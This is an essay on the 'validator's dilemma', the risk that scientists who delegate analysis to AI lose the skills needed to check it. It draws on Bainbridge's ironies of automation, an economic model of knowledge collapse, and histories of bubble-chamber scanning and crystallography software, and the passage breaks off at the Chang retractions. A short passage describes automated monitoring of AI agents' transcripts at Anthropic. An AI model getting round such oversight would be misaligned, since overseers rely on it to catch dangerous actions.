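# The validator's dilemma: checking AI-produced science while losing the skills to check it

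## What the validator's dilemma claims

The validator's dilemma is the argument that if the scientific profession hands its work to AI, it will gradually lose the ability to check that work. AI systems now write code, run analyses and draft papers, and scientists have to check the results. According to the argument, checking takes expertise that people build by doing such work themselves. The worry is greatest for graduate students, who have yet to build that expertise. The name has no established origin, and works that state the idea tend to call it "de-skilling" or to write of a training "pipeline" at risk. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written of a "paradox of supervision" among its own engineers.

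Suppose a doctoral student in economics wants to know whether a job-training programme raised employment. Two regions adopted it in different years. She gives the data to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task itself, and an hour later she has working code, a table and a paragraph concluding that the programme had no effect. Her supervisor asks her to confirm that the analysis is sound, but she has never done one like it by hand.

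The method is difference-in-differences, a standard way of estimating a policy's effect. The analyst takes the change in a place that adopted the policy and subtracts the change in a place that did not. The estimate is valid only if both places would have changed by the same amount without the policy. For example, suppose employment in two regions would have stayed flat without a programme. Region A adopts the programme in year 2, and its employment rises to 2 points above the starting level that year and 6 points above it in year 3, because the benefits build up. Region B adopts the programme in year 3 and gains 2 points that year. The programme therefore raised employment in both regions in every year it ran.

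The usual regression, with one term for each region and one for each year, averages two comparisons here. Between years 1 and 2, it compares A with B and gets 2 − 0 = +2. Between years 2 and 3, it compares B, the new adopter, with A. B rose by 2 and A rose by 4, which gives 2 − 4 = −2, so the two comparisons average to zero.

The code and arithmetic are correct, but the conclusion is wrong because region A stopped being a fair baseline once the programme was at work there. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on AI agents in the social sciences, uses the same method as its example. It argues that a student who has read the econometrics and worked through a case of staggered adoption by hand can evaluate AI-written code for it, while a student who only knows how to run the package cannot. This is an illustration, not a finding, but the faulty baseline in the two-region comparison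 is the kind of error the second student could miss.

### Four premises

Validation means deciding whether a result is correct and whether it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. The student's table passes the first half of that test and fails the second. The dilemma then rests on four premises:

1. Machine results contain errors that matter.
2. Catching those errors takes a certain human skill.
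3. People acquire that skill, and keep it, by doing the work themselves.
4. AI now does that work.

If all four premises hold, relying on AI weakens scientists' ability to check it. This is a dilemma because scientists who keep doing the work by hand give up much of the speed that made AI attractive. Anyone who thinks the dilemma is false has to reject at least one of the premises, which are quite different kinds of claim.

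The premise that errors occur is the easiest to support. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, point to hundreds of AI-invented references in more than 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. They also describe errors that are harder to see. An automated pipeline can produce a polished paper whose evaluation is invalid because test data leaked into the training data or because the metric was chosen after seeing the results. They call their list of risks deliberately exaggerated, an upper bound. But the premise holds even at a low error rate, as long as some errors would change a conclusion and aren't obvious.

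The claim that catching errors in AI-produced science takes a special skill rests on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and contact with practitioners and cannot fully write down. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists gain this knowledge by doing rather than reading, so published text does not contain it and models trained on that text lack it. A scientist who hands all the practical work to AI will lack it for the same reason. Yet people need this knowledge to judge an AI system's surprising results rather than treat the system as an "infallible oracle".

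That is a strong version of the claim, and it fits some cases better than others. The problem with staggered adoption is described in published work, so the student could read about it. But she may lack the habit of asking which comparisons a regression is making. It is an open question how much of that habit comes from reading and how much comes only from making the mistake a few times.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that researchers develop their skills through practice. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, describes doctoral research tasks as both producing scientific results and giving the researcher knowledge, method and judgement. AI can produce the results without the researcher acquiring any of these. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes doctoral training as an apprenticeship in which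 people learn to write by writing and to code by debugging.

One objection to the dilemma is that pocket calculators did not ruin mathematics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* responds that a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, whereas writing, synthesising the literature, forming hypotheses and analysing data are the main things researchers learn in training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. On that reading, the calculator is a poor counterexample because pupils never stopped doing sums by hand.

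### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. The literature often uses one word for both. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, warns of "de-skilling" above all among junior researchers, but the threat to a first-year student is never-skilling, because she has few skills to lose.

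Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. A researcher can detect deskilling by comparing the same people before and after they come to rely on a machine. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing people who trained with the machine to people who trained without it, and the result may take years to show. People are also more likely to notice their own deskilling. A professor whose statistics have gone rusty probably knows it and knows what to look up, while someone who never learned why region A is a bad baseline has no reason to look anything up.

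Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a separate problem. An expert can have every skill that a check requires and still accept the result because it looks finished and time is short. The invented references at NeurIPS are probably an example, since finding out whether a paper exists takes a minute's search and no tacit knowledge. The episode supports the premise that errors get through, but it is weak evidence that anyone lacked the skill to stop them. Many reports of missed AI errors are ambiguous in the same way. This matters in practice because more training will not help people who could already have caught the error but did not look.

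### Who has to check

Several people see a result on its way into the scientific record. The user of the tool, here the student, can inspect the prompt, the code, the logs and the data. Her supervisor may see a table and a summary. A referee gets the manuscript, and a reader gets the published version. Each has less information than the person before and relies on that person having checked the result.

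Humans remain responsible for research even when AI does the intellectual work. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, bar AI systems from authorship because they cannot carry legal or ethical responsibility. Salatino and colleagues describe the change in the researcher's role as a shift from "researcher-as-creator" to "researcher-as-curator."

Referees are poorly placed to catch errors that a student could not check for. According to *Position*, submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, grew 10.4-fold from 2014 to 2024 without matching growth in the number of reviewers. Salatino and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that AI may have generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR, in which case some referees are also delegating their checking to AI. Readers are the last people who could catch an error, and later papers and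 AI models trained on the literature build on whatever everyone else missed.

For now, the safeguard is often the supervisor, who ran her own regressions as a student and may well spot the problem with region A. But today's students will be the supervisors and referees of 2045, so the argument centres on training rather than the current quality of published work. Students could lose this practice even if they never choose to skip it. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of software-engineering researchers, includes one respondent's prediction that colleagues will need less low-level help from students, because teaching a student to do the work and inspect the output takes far longer than doing it oneself with AI.

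### How much of the work AI already does

Figures on how much research AI performs are scarce, and the most detailed ones concern AI research itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track this within the company. One of them, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

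Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. AI therefore largely performed the analysis behind the 26% figure, and outsiders cannot repeat it. The figure is still useful because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had objected in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the existing data consisted mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work people hand over to AI.

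Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle how large the effect is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers have to take much of this on trust.

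The effect on the humans is clearer. Rai, citing the company's stock-market filing, reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. There is more to review than people can read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. They also find that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

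Anthropic is an extreme case because its research is mostly software, its staff build the tool, and it has strong commercial reasons to use it. A field ecologist's work is very different. Still, the numbers show that in at least one kind of research, people can delegate work on a large scale while supervising it, and that this change can happen within months.

### Where the argument could fail

Testing AI-made research by its outcomes reduces the number of places where the skill of checking it matters, but not to zero. Salatino and colleagues raise the possibility that science will stop needing the skill, asking whether anyone has to establish the validity of such research so long as it has good effects. They imagine a cancer cure that nobody can explain but that animal and human tests confirm, and note that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are only partly understood. King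 (2026) lends this view some support in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, remarking that the physical world is not trying to deceive the experimenter. But somebody still has to analyse the data from a clinical trial, and the job-training study, which also tested outcomes, gave the wrong answer.

Some critics would object to the unexplained cure on other grounds. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri told Cummings (2024) that scientists may "use AI to produce more while understanding less", and *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) holds that uncritical adoption undermines academia's purposes, including advancing knowledge for humans and educating the young. Those objections would stand even if AI never made mistakes. The validator's dilemma concerns only whether anyone can tell when it does.

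Another way out of the dilemma is to have machines check machines, so that the skill need not be human. Anthropic already does this for its agents' conduct. Raj reports that automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Those monitors look for dangerous actions, not mistaken conclusions, so they don't show that the approach would work for science. For scientific results, much depends on whether the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, and someone still has to validate the checker. Mathematics is the most promising case because a program can verify every step of a suitably written proof.

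Another reply is that scientists may acquire other skills. Wilmers and colleagues find that hiring managers at Anthropic are putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation. This reply assumes that people can develop judgement without doing implementation work, which contradicts the premise about practice. The managers' preferences don't show whether that is possible, since the people they are hiring may have developed their judgement by doing such work.

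The premise that AI does the work differs from the others because people can deliberately make it false. A department can require its students to do some analyses by hand. A student can also use AI and still put in the effort. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* distinguishes students who question the output, which restores the difficulty, from students who copy it. It adds that copying is the rational strategy for a doctoral student who is short of resources and has no guidance from her institution.

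## The theoretical argument: ironies of automation applied to scientists

The best-known theory behind the validator's dilemma comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to the people who run a plant once a computer controls it. She wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and concluded that automation can expand the problems with human operators that engineers hoped it would remove.

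### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Bainbridge wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't think how to automate. He has to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires more skill than the old job did, because something unusual has probably happened, and the operator has had less practice.

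An AI research tool divides the work in much the same way. The economics student with the job-training data no longer writes code or runs regressions, but she still has to decide whether the comparison between the regions is fair, which is the hardest part. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) similarly writes that experimental scientists have to judge whether the equipment is working properly, whether the sample is typical and whether an odd reading is worth following up.

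Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor machines well. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. A classic remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also monitor a system less effectively the longer it has run acceptably. A researcher reading an AI agent's fiftieth report after forty-nine good ones has the same problem, and requiring her to sign each report may do no more to keep her attentive than the log does for operators.

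Even an attentive operator can't check the computer's decisions as they happen, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make them, it's unclear how the operator can tell which ones to accept. DeBardeleben describes the same problem in research, where a team of AI agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, and reviewing every step would erase much of the advantage of using them. Bainbridge also reports a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

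Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. He will struggle to tell whether a strange reading means the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own adjustment. Similarly, a scientist who hasn't run a regression for years could redo the AI's analysis by hand, get a different number, and not know which is wrong.

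Bainbridge expected mental skills to suffer too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. They retain little from classroom instruction without practical exercises. Her argument applies both to people who lose skills they once had (deskilling) and to people who never develop them (never-skilling).

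She also pointed out that even a fully skilled operator can lack a current picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build up that picture. The equivalent for a scientist is remembering which records they dropped and which model they tried and abandoned. If an agent made those choices, even an expert starts checking the work without that knowledge.

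In the one sentence of her paper that matters most for doctoral training, Bainbridge mentions "some concern" that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Today's senior scientists are in the same position as those operators. In Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?*, an academic warns that using AI systems as cheap "proxy graduate students" may endanger the next generation's training.

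This makes the argument hard to test. If Bainbridge was right, AI-assisted science should look well supervised for years, because its supervisors learned the work by doing it themselves. Good results from today's laboratories therefore wouldn't show whether she was right.

### Where a scientist differs from an operator

The biggest weakness in the analogy is that the student has more time than a reactor operator. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and that they do worse when they have to hurry. Some reactor failures develop within seconds, but the job-training table won't change while the student checks it. She can rerun the code, work out from the logs what the agent did, read about staggered adoption or ask a colleague. This extra time greatly weakens the arguments about vigilance and sudden takeovers. It also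 weakens the argument about fading skills, since a rusty expert can relearn, but it does little to help someone who never had the skill.

Science also has many readers. Suppose each one catches only 30% of errors, and they miss errors independently. Five readers would together miss 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which is less than a single expert who misses 20%. But if all five learned with the same AI tool and have the same blind spots, their misses are no longer independent, and together they may catch no more than one of them would alone.

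In other ways the scientist is worse off than the plant operator. A fault in a plant is often visible, for example when a temperature leaves its permitted range. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and she warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. A wrong regression table looks just like a right one from the start. An operator can also compare a reading with a target value on the display, but a researcher working on a new question usually has no target.

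### How weaker checkers can coexist with cleaner results

Even if scientists do become worse at checking, the scientific record may not get worse, because AI might also make fewer mistakes than people did. A simple formula keeps the two effects apart:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose that scientists working by hand get 10% of their results wrong and that skilled checkers catch 80% of those errors. Then 2% of all results (10% × 20%) are wrong and get through. Now suppose that AI does the work and gets only 2% wrong, while less skilled checkers catch only 30% of the errors. Then 1.4% of all results (2% × 70%) are wrong and get through, a smaller share than before even though the checkers are much worse.

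At an AI error rate of about 2.9%, the weaker checkers let through the same 2% as the skilled ones did (2.9% × 0.7 ≈ 2%). The results contain fewer errors than under the old arrangement if the AI's error rate is below this break-even point, and more if it is above. Showing that people lose skill is therefore not enough to show that science becomes less reliable.

These figures assume that the amount of science stays the same, which is unlikely. DeBardeleben cites preliminary figures from OpenAI, whose research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while physical testing stays expensive. The table, whose numbers are all invented, shows what happens if output grows tenfold.

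| Situation | Results | Error rate | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand, skilled checkers | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| AI work, weaker checkers | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| AI work, weaker checkers, tenfold output | 10,000 | 2% | 30% | 140 |
| AI work, skilled checkers, tenfold output | 10,000 | 2% | 80% | 40 |
| AI work, skilled checkers with time for one result in ten | 10,000 | 2% | 8% | 184 |

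Uncaught errors rise from 20 to 140, but correct results rise from 900 to 9,800, so each result is more likely to be right. That helps a reader who picks a result at random, but someone who has to clean up the literature has seven times as many hidden errors to find.

Skilled checkers would have let only 40 errors through, so lost skill accounts for 100 of the 140 that got through. But checkers also need enough time. If experts can read only a tenth of the output, they let 184 errors through, more than weak checkers who read everything.

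The formula treats errors as independent, but they may not be. A hundred economists making different mistakes will often contradict one another, which alerts readers that something is wrong. If they all use one AI agent that handles staggered adoption badly, the same error appears in every study and the studies seem to confirm each other. A whole subfield could then be wrong even if the average error rate were low. LaBRI's *The Industrialization of Research* asks who would catch errors if the systems that produce results and the systems that validate them share the same biases.

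Some errors also do more harm than others, so fewer uncaught errors can do more harm in total. Twenty errors that each do one unit of harm add up to 20 units, but fourteen add up to 32 if two of them are in drug-safety studies and do 10 units each while the other twelve do one unit each.

The share of errors caught is also a poor measure of skill. Suppose that 80 of every 100 errors in work done by hand are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that checkers catch only the obvious ones. If an AI system makes only the 20 subtle errors, the share caught drops from 80% to zero, even though the checkers are as skilled as before and the same 20 errors get through. A study finding that scientists catch a smaller share of errors in AI work would therefore not by itself show deskilling.

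### An economic model of knowledge loss

The formula doesn't explain why people would stop learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, cite that paper when they suggest that the loss of human expertise may be a more fundamental threat to science than the pressure on peer review.

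In the model, each generation has to make decisions that require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms. The main assumptions are these:

- Context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
- Effort spent on learning produces both kinds at once. It helps with the person's own case and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
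- Each person's addition is too small to benefit them, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI gives advice about the specific case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

Good AI advice gives people less reason to study their own case, so each of them sensibly makes less effort. But that effort also kept general knowledge up to date, so general knowledge declines. With less general knowledge, studying one's own case is less worthwhile, so people make even less effort.

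A small calculation shows how the stock of knowledge changes. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. Human effort adds h to the precision in each period. Change in the world then adds d to the variance:

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + h) + d

If X = 1, h = 1 and d = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so the next X is also 1 and knowledge holds steady. If AI halves the contribution from effort, so that h = 0.5, the next X is about 0.86, and X would eventually settle at about 0.78 if h stayed at 0.5. In the full model, h doesn't stay at 0.5, because people make less effort as X falls.

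Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than about 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level but survives. If effort falls by more than that, a community that starts below a tipping point slides towards having no general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "knowledge collapse". Once the AI's advice is accurate enough, this happens to every such community, wherever it starts. Even when people respond less sharply, general knowledge approaches zero as the AI's accuracy increases without limit.

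Doctoral training is a reason to expect the milder outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less sensitive to incentives. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model from MIT's Stone Center, states that AI erodes but doesn't eliminate collective knowledge where training is mandatory. However, a rule that a student must spend five years on a doctorate doesn't require her to do the analysis herself.

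The result depends on the assumption that general knowledge is a by-product of the effort that AI replaces. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' example of a software engineer, who gains by fixing her own bug but gains little by explaining the fix to others. It fits published science less well, because scientists build careers on contributing general knowledge, but it fits the skill of checking better, because a student who runs an analysis to get a result also becomes a better judge of analyses.

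The complete collapse also depends on assuming that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension that covers settings such as formal proof checking, where AI can produce something new. A low-knowledge state then replaces the state with no general knowledge, although more accurate advice still reduces how much people know.

The model may fit scientists poorly for other reasons too. People in it inherit general knowledge from a shared public record, which leaves out tacit knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a different model, by Enrique Ide, in which firms automate entry-level tasks and so stop novices from learning tacit knowledge from experts. That is closer to the validator's dilemma. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the Acemoglu model never overlap and that including an older generation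 would change its main results about stability. In a laboratory, the older generation is the supervisors, who could slow the decline by teaching what they know, but Bainbridge's worry returns if they themselves learned with AI.

### The reply that skills move to a higher level

The best reply to Bainbridge and to the economic model is that people will lose some skills and use the freed effort to build more valuable ones. Gross and colleagues worry about training, but they note that earlier research technologies such as computers also let scientists work at a higher level of abstraction. Few researchers now invert large matrices by hand, and hardly anyone thinks statistics has suffered as a result.

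Even Bainbridge's paper contains some support for this. She describes a study in which pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when they had an autopilot, presumably because it freed them to think about other things. But in abnormal weather and similar conditions, they reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the problem. So people don't always use the attention that automation frees for higher-level work.

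The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* suggests that the higher-level work might be choosing the questions, making vague ideas precise, running experiments that robots can't yet do, checking that the statistics support the conclusions, and picking out what is worth reading. The essay predicts that each role will last only until AI does it better or readers trust AI more. It compares this change with the industrialisation of textiles, which ruined many hand spinners and weavers but gave almost everyone better clothes.

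The textile comparison leaves out checking. A buyer can judge many qualities of a shirt by wearing it, without knowing how to weave, but a reader can't judge a regression table by looking at it. The matrix example works because software inverts matrices reliably and people can test it against known answers. Moving to a higher level is safe when the level below needs little checking, or when people can check it without having done the work.

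It is unclear whether people can develop the higher-level skills without doing the lower-level work. DeBardeleben expects expertise to shift towards experimental design, measurement and responding to anomalies, but adds that scientists acquire the necessary judgement partly through work that agents may now do. Scientists learn what deserves a second look through routine contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data. King includes "tacit experimental understanding" among the things humans still do better than AI scientists.

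The job-training example does give the reply some support, however. The student can learn why the regression was wrong from a toy example with two regions and some subtraction, without writing any code. Bainbridge thought people need practical exercises, which is a weaker claim than saying they need to do all the work by hand. A few well-chosen exercises might teach much of what years of routine analysis used to teach, or they might teach only the errors that a teacher already knows about.

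### What theory can and cannot establish

Theory can show which inferences are unsafe. The uncaught-error formula shows that a loss of skill doesn't necessarily make the literature less reliable, and that a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer hidden mistakes. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to distrust reassuring results from people who learned before the tools existed. The economic model shows that the next generation can end up knowing less even when each person makes a sensible choice about learning.

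Theory alone can't show how large these effects are among scientists. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and the threshold of 4 comes from algebra, not from measurements of scientists' behaviour. Bainbridge's evidence comes from operators and pilots, and it doesn't show how quickly a statistician's judgement fades or how much practice would preserve it.

To find out whether hidden errors are increasing, researchers would have to measure both how often AI is wrong and how often people notice, for the same kind of result.

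## Historical evidence: film scanning and crystallography

In the 1960s, particle physicists automated the analysis of photographs and compared the machine's mistakes with people's. Crystallographers, who use X-rays to find out how atoms are arranged in a crystal, automated most of their work over the following decades. Enough time has passed in both fields to see what happened to people's skills.

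### Bubble-chamber film

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Physicists photographed the trails from several angles and calculated each particle's momentum from the curve of its track in a magnetic field. Earlier cloud chambers had recorded a few interesting collisions a day, and physicists could keep up using a projector, some geometry and a slide rule. By the end of 1965, three bubble chambers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were producing over 300,000 photographs a week, according to *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* (Powell).

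Physicists delegated most of the visual inspection of film to other people before automating any of it. Laboratories trained scanners, many of them women, to search the film. CERN's *Women scanners (Archives)* preserves photographs of them and their equipment. A scanner compared the different views, picked out the interesting collisions among unrelated tracks, and sketched them. An operator then measured points along each track with a precision microscope, and a computer reconstructed the collision.

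*Fortran, physics, and human nature* (Galison, 1992) treats the dispute over automating film scanning as partly a dispute about what a physicist is. Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) contrasts Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley, which kept people in the measuring loop, with Lew Kowarski and others at CERN, who wanted to remove them. *SMP-1 Scanning and Measuring Projector* (Alvarez, Davey and colleagues, 1962) describes an instrument that reflects the Berkeley approach. A person found the tracks and guided the measurement, while the machine worked out exact coordinates from a grid of reference marks.

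At CERN, Powell and the physicist Paul Hough developed a machine that moved a tiny spot of light across each photograph about 1,500 times and sent the position of every dark point to a computer. Powell said the aim was to reduce human intervention as far as possible. The program searched for a pattern only in the region its writers had specified. If a reference mark lay just outside that region, the computer reported finding nothing, and the physicist had no sign that it had missed something.

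This worked without people for simple pictures from spark chambers, another kind of detector, at up to 1,800 pictures an hour. Bubble-chamber pictures contained too many background tracks, so a person still had to search the film and mark three rough points on each track to show the program where to measure. In practice, the machine replaced only the people who did the measuring. The laboratories also differed less than this contrast suggests. Berkeley helped to build the prototype of CERN's machine, and Powell reports that Brookhaven and then Berkeley made the first attempts to select bubble-chamber events automatically.

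Powell worried less about average accuracy than about occasional large errors that gave no obvious sign of trouble, because one badly measured track could lead physicists to misidentify a collision. His colleagues therefore compared 691 events they had measured both by machine and by hand. The two methods led to different interpretations of 23 events. The machine was wrong in 11 of these and the hand measurement in 7, and the other 5 remained unsolved. Two equally reliable methods would split 18 errors at least that unevenly about half the time, so the comparison doesn't show that either was better. It also couldn't reveal events that both methods got wrong in the same way.

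The physicists could run this test only because they still had people who could measure by hand. A laboratory that had already let them go would have had no hand measurements to compare with the machine's.

In a second, less reassuring comparison, people and the machine agreed on which spark-chamber pictures to accept in about 92% of several thousand cases. Powell attributed most of the disagreements to causes he considered legitimate, such as a spark too faint for the machine to detect reliably. But if faint sparks were more common in one kind of collision than another, leaving out those pictures would have biased the results. A physicist would have needed to know how the detector behaved to suspect this.

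Hand measurement gave way first, while scanning lasted about as long as the film did. CERN's *Bubble chamber photo from 1961* says that the laboratory's two-metre chamber started up in 1965 and took more than 40 million photographs in 12 years. The laboratory's archive includes a scanning table from 1972. Electronic detectors then replaced film and left scanners with almost nothing to do. The skill disappeared because the task did, so this is a weak precedent for AI, whose results will still need checking. Physicists kept the skill of judging whether a reconstructed collision made sense. The comparison suggests that errors were about as common with the machine as without it in 1965, but it can't show what happened later.

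### How software took over crystallography

When X-rays pass through a crystal, they scatter into a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave, and adding up the waves gives a map of where the electrons are, and therefore where the atoms are. In one dimension, leaving out constants, the density at position x is:

ρ(x) = Σ F_h cos(2πhx − φ_h)

The brightness of a spot gives the wave's strength, F, but the experiment doesn't record its phase, φ, which determines where the crests fall. Suppose two waves have equal strength, and the second repeats twice as often as the first. If their crests line up at x = 0, the sum has one tall peak there. If the second wave shifts by half a cycle, the sum has two lower peaks instead. The spots are equally bright in both cases, but one map suggests a single atom and the other suggests two.

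Crystallographers working by hand had to find phases that gave a chemically sensible map, often by first locating a heavy atom, and then adjust the model until it fitted the data. *Structure validation in chemical crystallography* (Spek, 2009) reports that a routine small-molecule structure took several months in the late 1960s. Direct methods then let crystallographers calculate likely phases from the diffraction spots themselves. These methods use the fact that some combinations of phases are much more probable than others, for example because electron density can't be negative. With good crystals, they essentially solved the problem of finding phases for small molecules. By 2009 a crystallographer could collect the data, solve the structure and submit a report within a day. The number of published structures grew from about 1,000 in 1967 to over 35,000 in 2007.

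Spek, who wrote much of the software for checking structures, described a problem very close to the validator's dilemma. Non-experts were running many of the analyses with black-box software and lacked the experience to avoid mistakes that an expert might find obvious. Many places no longer offered formal training in crystallography, and there were far fewer experienced referees. Some users warned about a crystal's symmetry wrote back to ask what the warning meant.

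The errors could change the chemistry. In 2007 one group announced a new compound that turned out to be borax, a common mineral. The software had let them label oxygen atoms as nitrogen and boron atoms as carbon, and a journal co-editor recognised the structure. Another group discussed unusual differences between bond lengths that were artefacts of overlooking a symmetry in the crystal. The error came to light after a reader suggested that the symmetry had been missed. In both cases the referees missed a problem that someone who knew what to look for could spot in the published structure.

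It isn't clear whether the rate of such errors rose. Spek reports that software flagged 384 possible changes of symmetry among 35,760 structures that a major database added in 2006 and early 2007, or about 1%. Some of these may have been false alarms, and there is no comparable figure for structures that people solved by hand. The number of errors probably rose anyway. At a constant error rate of 1%, the growth in publication would have raised the number of wrong structures from 10 a year to 350.

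### Writing the expert's checks into software

For decades, co-editors of the International Union of Crystallography's journals checked submitted structures by hand. *Applied and implied semantics in crystallographic publishing* explains that the growing number of papers made this unsustainable. The union had adopted a standard computer-readable file for reporting structures, the CIF, and by the mid-1990s its editorial office used programs to assemble a report on each file. This system became checkCIF, which anyone can run on a structure and which many journals now require.

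One of the software's most effective tests is based on the expert knowledge that two bonded atoms should vibrate by about the same amount along the bond between them. If a chemist labels an oxygen atom as nitrogen, the model has too few electrons at that spot, and the fitting program compensates by making the atom appear to vibrate less. The mismatch with its neighbour then triggers an alert. The borax structure produced such alerts.

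A user can run the test without knowing why it works, but may need to know why to respond to the result. *Obtaining the best results* gives the example of a nitrogen atom in the wrong place in a ring, which produces three minor alerts that each look harmless but together point to the mistake. Alerts can also be wrong. Spek describes a correct structure for which checkCIF proposed a higher symmetry. The data could also be fitted with the higher symmetry, and the evidence against it included two angles that differed from 90° by only 0.3°. More than a decade later, Spek (2020) still warned in *checkCIF validation ALERTS* that less trained authors could misunderstand or ignore signals that were clear to experienced ones.

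Spek found that automated checking had essentially eliminated long-standing errors such as missed symmetry from three of the union's journals, but not from many others. Most major journals also asked for the checks, but many structures still appeared without serious inspection by an expert. This suggests that the software worked best when someone competent read its output. However, trained crystallographers are probably more likely to publish in crystallography journals, which may explain part of the difference.

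Most users could no longer solve a routine structure by hand, while a smaller group of specialists could still judge a difficult one. These specialists also wrote the validation tests, which Spek says were often based on experience and tradition rather than science.

### The Chang retractions

Protein structures are harder to check, because protein crystals usually give blurrier maps and checkCIF doesn't cover them. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the first structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein related to ones that pump drugs out of cells. By 2005, the group had published four more papers on MsbA and another transporter, EmrE. All five papers were wrong, and *Retraction for Ma and Chang* (2007) attributes the errors to an in-house program that had changed a sign in the data.

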